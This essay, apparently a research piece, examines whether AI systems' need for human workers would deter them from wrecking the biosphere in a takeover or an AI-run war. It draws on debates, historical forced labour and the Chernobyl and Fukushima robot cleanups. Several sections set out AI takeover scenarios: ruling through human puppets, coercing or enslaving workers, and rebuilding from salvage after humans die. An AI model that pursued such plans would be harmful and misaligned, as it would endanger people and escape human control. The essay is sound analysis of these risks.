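Companies could collect most of these figures each year without stopping production. The figures should be in physical quantities rather than dollars. They should cover the worst sites as well as the best, because industry depends on its remote substations as much as on its showcase factories.

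Samsung reportedly aims to run its chip factories without people by 2030, which offers an early test of these forecasts. If the company came close, Lee's 20-year minimum would look much too cautious. If its maintenance robots still needed technicians in 2030, the rest of the supply chain would have to catch up in about six years for Cotra's ten-year forecast to hold.

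## Whether the dependence would protect people in a war between AI systems

Until machine industry can run without human workers, an AI system that ruins the biosphere also ruins the mines, chip factories and power stations that keep it running. It therefore has a reason to avoid doing so, even if it cares nothing for people. AI Impacts used this argument against the idea that an AI would suddenly kill everyone, and it seems to apply to war as well. If AI systems ran the armies and industries of rival countries, each would still need electricians and miners, who need harvests.

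Dependence would protect people only if the AI needs a large number of them, has no other way to keep going, understands its own dependence and wants to survive. In a war, it must also expect that the damage would hurt it more than help it win.

### Keeping only the necessary workers

An AI system that depends on human workers has a practical reason to keep them alive, but that reason doesn't extend to other people, and a few farming regions could feed the workers.

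The simplest way for an AI to keep workers is to pay them. Miners already dig copper without knowing who will use it, and a company under an AI's control could pay wages like any other. The AI could also hide that it was in charge. In the scenario in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI takes over one country and rules through human puppets because the public would object if it ruled openly. The essay adds that an AI could dominate the world without any robots by enslaving people, though it would then remain vulnerable to them.

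A large workforce is harder to coerce than a small one. AI Impacts doubted that an AI could get all the necessary workers to cooperate. In the conversation with Cotra, Lee hoped that people who took all their orders from an AI through earpieces would not put up with it.

History is less reassuring. By 1944, Nazi Germany was using more than 7 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war as laborers, about a quarter of its workforce. It did this while fighting a war, without cameras or software to watch the laborers. But it relied on millions of willing Germans to guard and train them, and many laborers worked slowly or damaged what they made.

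Sabotage is easiest in skilled work, where a supervisor may not be able to tell it from bad luck. A technician who leaves a few stray particles in an etching chamber can spoil wafers for weeks. Moving the expertise into machines would make this kind of sabotage harder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that superintelligent AI might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. An AI could easily replace such workers, so each would have little power to bargain or resist.

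The need for workers could therefore protect tens of millions of people while leaving billions unprotected, and even the workers might not be free.

### Living on salvage

An AI system might also survive on what people left behind while it rebuilt. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued this in an online debate. He imagined that all humans died at once, leaving an AI as capable as a great scientist, with one chip to run it, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from houses and data centers, and each new set could run another copy of the AI. The robots could also repair one another and build more robots from scrap.

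Solar panels last about 30 years, and Byrnes expects chips could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and clean. In that time, the growing population could learn to make chips by simpler methods than today's. For example, a beam of electrons can draw very fine circuits without an EUV machine. This method is far too slow for commercial mass production, but an AI with no human competitors could compensate by building enormous numbers of electron-beam machines.

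Byrnes's opponent replied that the equipment would fail first, because the power supply would break down within weeks or months. Byrnes pointed out that the solar panels in the example don't need a grid. Many home systems shut down when the grid does, but a resourceful engineer could rewire one using car batteries. The opponent then conceded that such an AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

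Another critic thought the robots were the weak point, because each robot made from scrap would be less precise and reliable than the one that built it, and the work would wear out the builder. For example, if a robot works for 1,000 hours before it wears out, and building another takes 400 hours, it can make 2.5 copies of itself. But if each generation lasts 20 percent less time than the one before, robots in the sixth generation can make only about 0.8 copies each. The population would grow roughly tenfold and then start to shrink. The AI could avoid this only by improving its robots faster than their quality declined.

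The hand that XPeng tested driving screws lasted about a month, so a working life of 1,000 hours is already generous for it. Byrnes agreed that a single robot wouldn't get much done. Today's humanoids are probably too few and too clumsy for this kind of recovery, but millions of better ones might be enough. An AI could have that many robots before its mines and factories could run without people, so it might be willing to take the risk while industry still needed human workers.

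War would make salvage harder than in Byrnes's example, where every chip, solar panel and robot stays intact. A war would destroy many of them, and smoke could reduce the output of the remaining panels.

### Production without robots

The most direct way around the shortage of robots would be a technology that doesn't need them. The essay on robotic infrastructure lists the advantages of molecular nanotechnology, microscopic machines that could copy themselves and build things atom by atom. An AI could develop it quickly and in secret, and it would work without people. Opponents could see an ordinary robot industry from outside and attack it before it was finished.

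Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra's prediction that a civilization of superhuman AI systems would probably develop technology of this kind within a year or two. The article argues that people who make such forecasts should think harder about what the inventions would require.

Bacteria show that microscopic machines can copy themselves, but no one has made any that can produce a computer chip or replace a power station. An AI would have to test its designs for such machines, and until they worked, it would depend on ordinary laboratories with human suppliers. Living cells might be the easiest starting point, but many feed on sugars that come from plants, so an industry based on them could still need crops after it no longer needed people to grow them.

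This objection is hard to assess because it relies on technology that doesn't exist. The possibility of such technology mainly makes restraint less predictable, since a laboratory breakthrough could end the need for workers without the visible signs that a robot industry would give.

### Mistakes and indifference to survival

An AI system could misjudge how much it still needs people. Suppose that ruining farmland would make its future 10 percent more valuable if its industry survived, but worthless if its industry failed. It should hold back if the chance of failure is more than about 9 percent. If the AI estimated that chance at 5 percent when it was really 50 percent, it would ruin the farmland even though holding back would be better for it.

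Mistakes become more likely near the threshold, when it may be unclear whether industry still needs its last workers. The risk also grows with the number of AI systems. If ten systems each had an independent 5 percent chance of making this mistake, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them would make it.

Even an accurate estimate of its dependence on people might not lead an AI to show restraint in a war. An AI that expects to survive has good reason to wait until it no longer needs people. But an AI that thought it had a 60 percent chance of defeat within the year might prefer a plan with a 50 percent chance of wrecking its own industry.

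Some systems may not value their survival at all, just as some people kill others and then themselves, as AI Impacts noted. A military AI ordered to win a particular battle might have no goals beyond it, and so no reason to care whether chip factories were still running ten years later.

Human leaders have sometimes been just as indifferent. In March 1945, as Allied armies advanced into Germany, Hitler ordered the destruction of the country's factories, bridges and power supply. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, worked with local officials and industrialists to prevent most of it. They disobeyed partly because they wanted a country to live in after the war. An automated chain of command might contain no one with such a reason.

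### Shared damage in a war

In a war, each side would depend mainly on its own workers, but much of the environmental damage would affect both. Smoke from burning cities can spread across a hemisphere, and a poor harvest in one large exporting country raises food prices everywhere. Whether this encourages restraint depends on what each side is trying to achieve. The net value of a damaging action to one side is:

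B − C + wD

- B is the direct military or industrial benefit.
- C is the damage to that side's own industry, including the loss of workers.
- D is the damage to the rival's industry.
- w is how much that side values harm to its rival. It is 0 if the side cares only about its own industry, and 1 if it cares only about the gap between the two.

Suppose the action brings a benefit of 2, and the shared damage costs each side 10, measured in percentage points of its industrial capacity:

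| Situation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each side cares only about its own industry | 2 − 10 | −8, so it holds back |
| Each side cares only about its lead | 2 − 10 + 10 | +2, so it goes ahead |
| The same, but one side has automated more and loses only 3 | 2 − 3 + 10 | +9 for that side |

If each side cares only about its lead over the other, damage that hurts both equally does not deter either. If one side has automated more, it can even use environmental damage as a weapon, because the other side still needs more workers and would be hurt more. Dependence on people therefore protects them less when it is unequal, as it probably would be between countries that automated at different speeds.

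The calculation leaves out retaliation and the possibility that both sides collapse. Nuclear powers have avoided full-scale war with one another since 1945, partly because each expected to suffer intolerable damage. AI systems that valued their survival might reach a similar balance. But threats to retaliate for damage to soil or climate are less convincing, because such damage can build up for decades and have many causes, while a nuclear attack is sudden and usually easy to trace.

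Each side's need for workers could also make them targets. During the Second World War, Britain bombed German cities partly to drive factory workers from their homes and so reduce production. An AI system would have the same military reason to attack its enemy's workers, even while it protected its own.

Shared suppliers might give both sides a reason to spare some of the same people. An attack that killed ASML's engineers or closed the quartz quarries at Spruce Pine would eventually hurt every maker of advanced chips. But that harm would matter little to a side that had large stockpiles or expected a short war. European countries depended heavily on trade with one another in 1914 and still went to war.

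War could also shorten the period in which the dependence offers any protection. Kokotajlo expects enormous pressure to build a robot economy, because whoever had one first would gain unprecedented economic and military advantages. A country that feared losing its workers to bombs, hunger or conscription would have even more reason to automate their jobs.

### Robots on the roof at Chernobyl

The asymmetry depends on machines being able to keep working where people can't. The cleanup after the nuclear accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, tested this severely. The explosion in April 1986 threw pieces of reactor fuel and graphite onto the roofs around the destroyed reactor, and the Soviet authorities wanted to clear the roofs before restarting the reactor next door.

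The Soviet authorities first tried to clean up Chernobyl with machines. Yuri Semiolenko, the official responsible for the decontamination, later told a robotics conference that the cleanup had used machines ranging from converted moon rovers to radio-controlled bulldozers. According to Anderson, in *Soviet Official Admits That Robots Couldn't Handle Chernobyl Cleanup*, one after another failed because of radiation, moisture and debris. The ruin was still emitting 1,000 rads an hour, enough to give a person a fatal dose in about half an hour.

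The authorities then sent soldiers. Chernobyl History's *Cleaning of the 3-rd Chernobyl power unit* reports that 1,021 of them worked on the roof in September 1986, using brooms, buckets and shovels. Each could stay for up to 3 minutes before reaching the dose limit of 20 rem, four times what an American nuclear worker may now receive in a year. Together they could have done at most about 51 hours of work. Another 1,500 people continued the job in December.

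Gizmodo gives a limit of 40 seconds. The two figures may describe different parts of the roof, since radiation varied greatly from place to place. A person would receive 20 rem in 3 minutes at 400 rem an hour, but in 24 seconds at 3,000 rem an hour.

The STR-1 and Mobot robots cleared debris from the roof, but according to Gizmodo the job required more skill than they had. Valery Legasov, a Soviet chemist who helped direct the response, said that strong radiation disabled the robots' electronics, usually their control modules. ChernobylX (2021) quotes him as saying that the most reliable machines were bulldozers, either radio-controlled or with lead around the cab to protect a human driver.

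Robots also failed for more ordinary reasons. The CIA's *Soviet Use of Imported and Domestic Robots for Chernobyl' Cleanup Operations* (1987) describes West German robots that broke down soon after they arrived because an unsteady power supply burned out their electronics. It also recounts Soviet workers sabotaging equipment to avoid going back to the site. An AI that relied on forced labor might face the same kind of resistance. The CIA labeled the report "not fully evaluated", and some of its claims look doubtful. For example, it says hundreds of workers received fatal doses early in the cleanup, while official accounts put the early deaths at about 30.

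Even ordinary electronics can often survive at least ten times the radiation dose that would kill a person, so a robot at Chernobyl might have outlasted any one soldier. But the army could send another soldier onto the roof every few minutes. It had thousands of replacements who could already use a shovel and climb over rubble, and only a few robots, none of which could do both well.

Eleven years later, *Needs Assessment for Remote Systems Technology at the Chornobyl Unit 4 Shelter* (Carteret, Hamel and colleagues, 1997) concluded that remote-controlled machines could reliably do many of the remaining tasks. It recommended starting with simple machines in places that were easy to reach. The machines would need a practice site, maintenance workshops and trained operators.

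### Fukushima in 2026

Robots have improved a great deal since 1986, as the cleanup at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shows. Three of the plant's reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami in 2011. In March 2026, a drone inside the Unit 3 reactor filmed a hole in its pressure vessel, according to the Associated Press's *Drone video from inside a Fukushima reactor shows a hole* (2026).

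In June 2026, the plant's owner, TEPCO, began removing fuel from a storage pool at Unit 2. Workers in a control room operate three cranes that lift the fuel into shielded containers. *Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly* (2026), a Jiji Press report, describes their repeated practice on mock fuel with almost the same shape and weight as real fuel.

Melted fuel is much harder to remove. About 880 tonnes of hazardous material remain inside the Fukushima plant (AFP, *Snake-like robot unveiled for Fukushima debris removal*, 2026). By October 2026, TEPCO had removed about 0.9 grams in two attempts (Jiji Press, *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*, 2026). That is roughly a billionth of the total, though both attempts were meant only to collect samples.

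TEPCO's newest machine is a 22-meter, 4.6-tonne robot arm that has to pass through an opening with 1 to 2 centimeters to spare. IRID's *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation inside Primary Containment* (2026) says that the research institute, which developed the arm, had worked on the investigation technology since 2017. The Yomiuri Shimbun reported that the arm began work inside the reactor's containment vessel on October 2, 2026, after four postponements.

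TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026), a progress report from February, and TEPCO's July update describe how much human help the arm needed before it started:

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| Some parts had deteriorated with age by the time of testing | Engineers replaced them and similar parts |
| Cameras tolerated less radiation than their maker had promised, and TEPCO couldn't get spares | Engineers fitted another model, which operators will have to replace during the work |
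| Crews had made a mistake with the order of pipes on an earlier device | TEPCO built a mock-up to train them in installation |
| One of the arm's joints would not release in July | Engineers checked the wiring, tried shaking the joint loose and decided the motor needed replacing |

A second robot, which has two arms, sits in a sealed box at the entrance. It can change the main arm's cameras and tools, and help pull the main arm out if a motor fails. This is a small example of machines repairing machines, but people control the second robot remotely. If it breaks down too, TEPCO expects replacing it would take a long time.

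TEPCO's progress has been slow partly because it has only one arm of this kind and can't risk leaving it stuck in the opening. An AI system fighting a war might send in a hundred cheaper robots and accept losing most of them. Japan also plans to use AI-controlled robots at Fukushima, with a budget of about 400 billion yen, and TEPCO hopes to begin removing melted fuel from Unit 3 on a large scale in fiscal 2037 (Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*).

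Most of a ruined Earth would be less damaging to machines than the inside of a melted reactor, since dead soil does not harm a robot and a solar panel can work beside a failed wheat field. But even tough machines need people working somewhere safer to build, test and repair them, as Chernobyl and Fukushima show. If environmental damage were global, those people might have nowhere safe to work.

### When people stop being useful

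As industry automated, the reason for restraint might grow at first, while AI systems directed more people into mines and factories, and then shrink as robots replaced them. Once only a few thousand workers were left, an AI could feed them from stored food and would have little practical reason to protect the wider biosphere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect people's usefulness to end completely. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people are rarely the most efficient solution to any problem. Their examples include chess, in which a person working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone, and medical diagnosis, in which doctors who use AI often do worse than the AI by itself. They expect that people would likewise only slow down a superintelligence that was building a power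 station or designing an experiment.

Chess is weak evidence about whether an AI could run power stations without people, because a chess program doesn't need to do physical work. A superintelligence might find people inefficient and still have to employ them until it had enough robots. But Yudkowsky and Soares are describing what happens once it has them, and a calculation about land supports their argument. Cropland averages 0.19 hectares per person, and solar panels on that area could produce about 19 kilowatts, averaged over day and night. If a robot and the computers that control it used 1 kilowatt, the land that feeds one person could power about 19 robots.

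This comparison matters only where land is scarce, and an AI could put its solar panels in deserts first. Keeping some people alive would also take very little of a large machine economy's resources. But an AI would still need a motive to do so, such as valuing people for their own sake.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a stage well beyond bare self-sufficiency, when people would be "worse than useless" for mining, generating energy or any other measurable physical goal. By then, every country would rely entirely on automated armed forces, and Cotra thinks AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. A war at that stage could destroy every farm on Earth without depriving either side of workers it needed.
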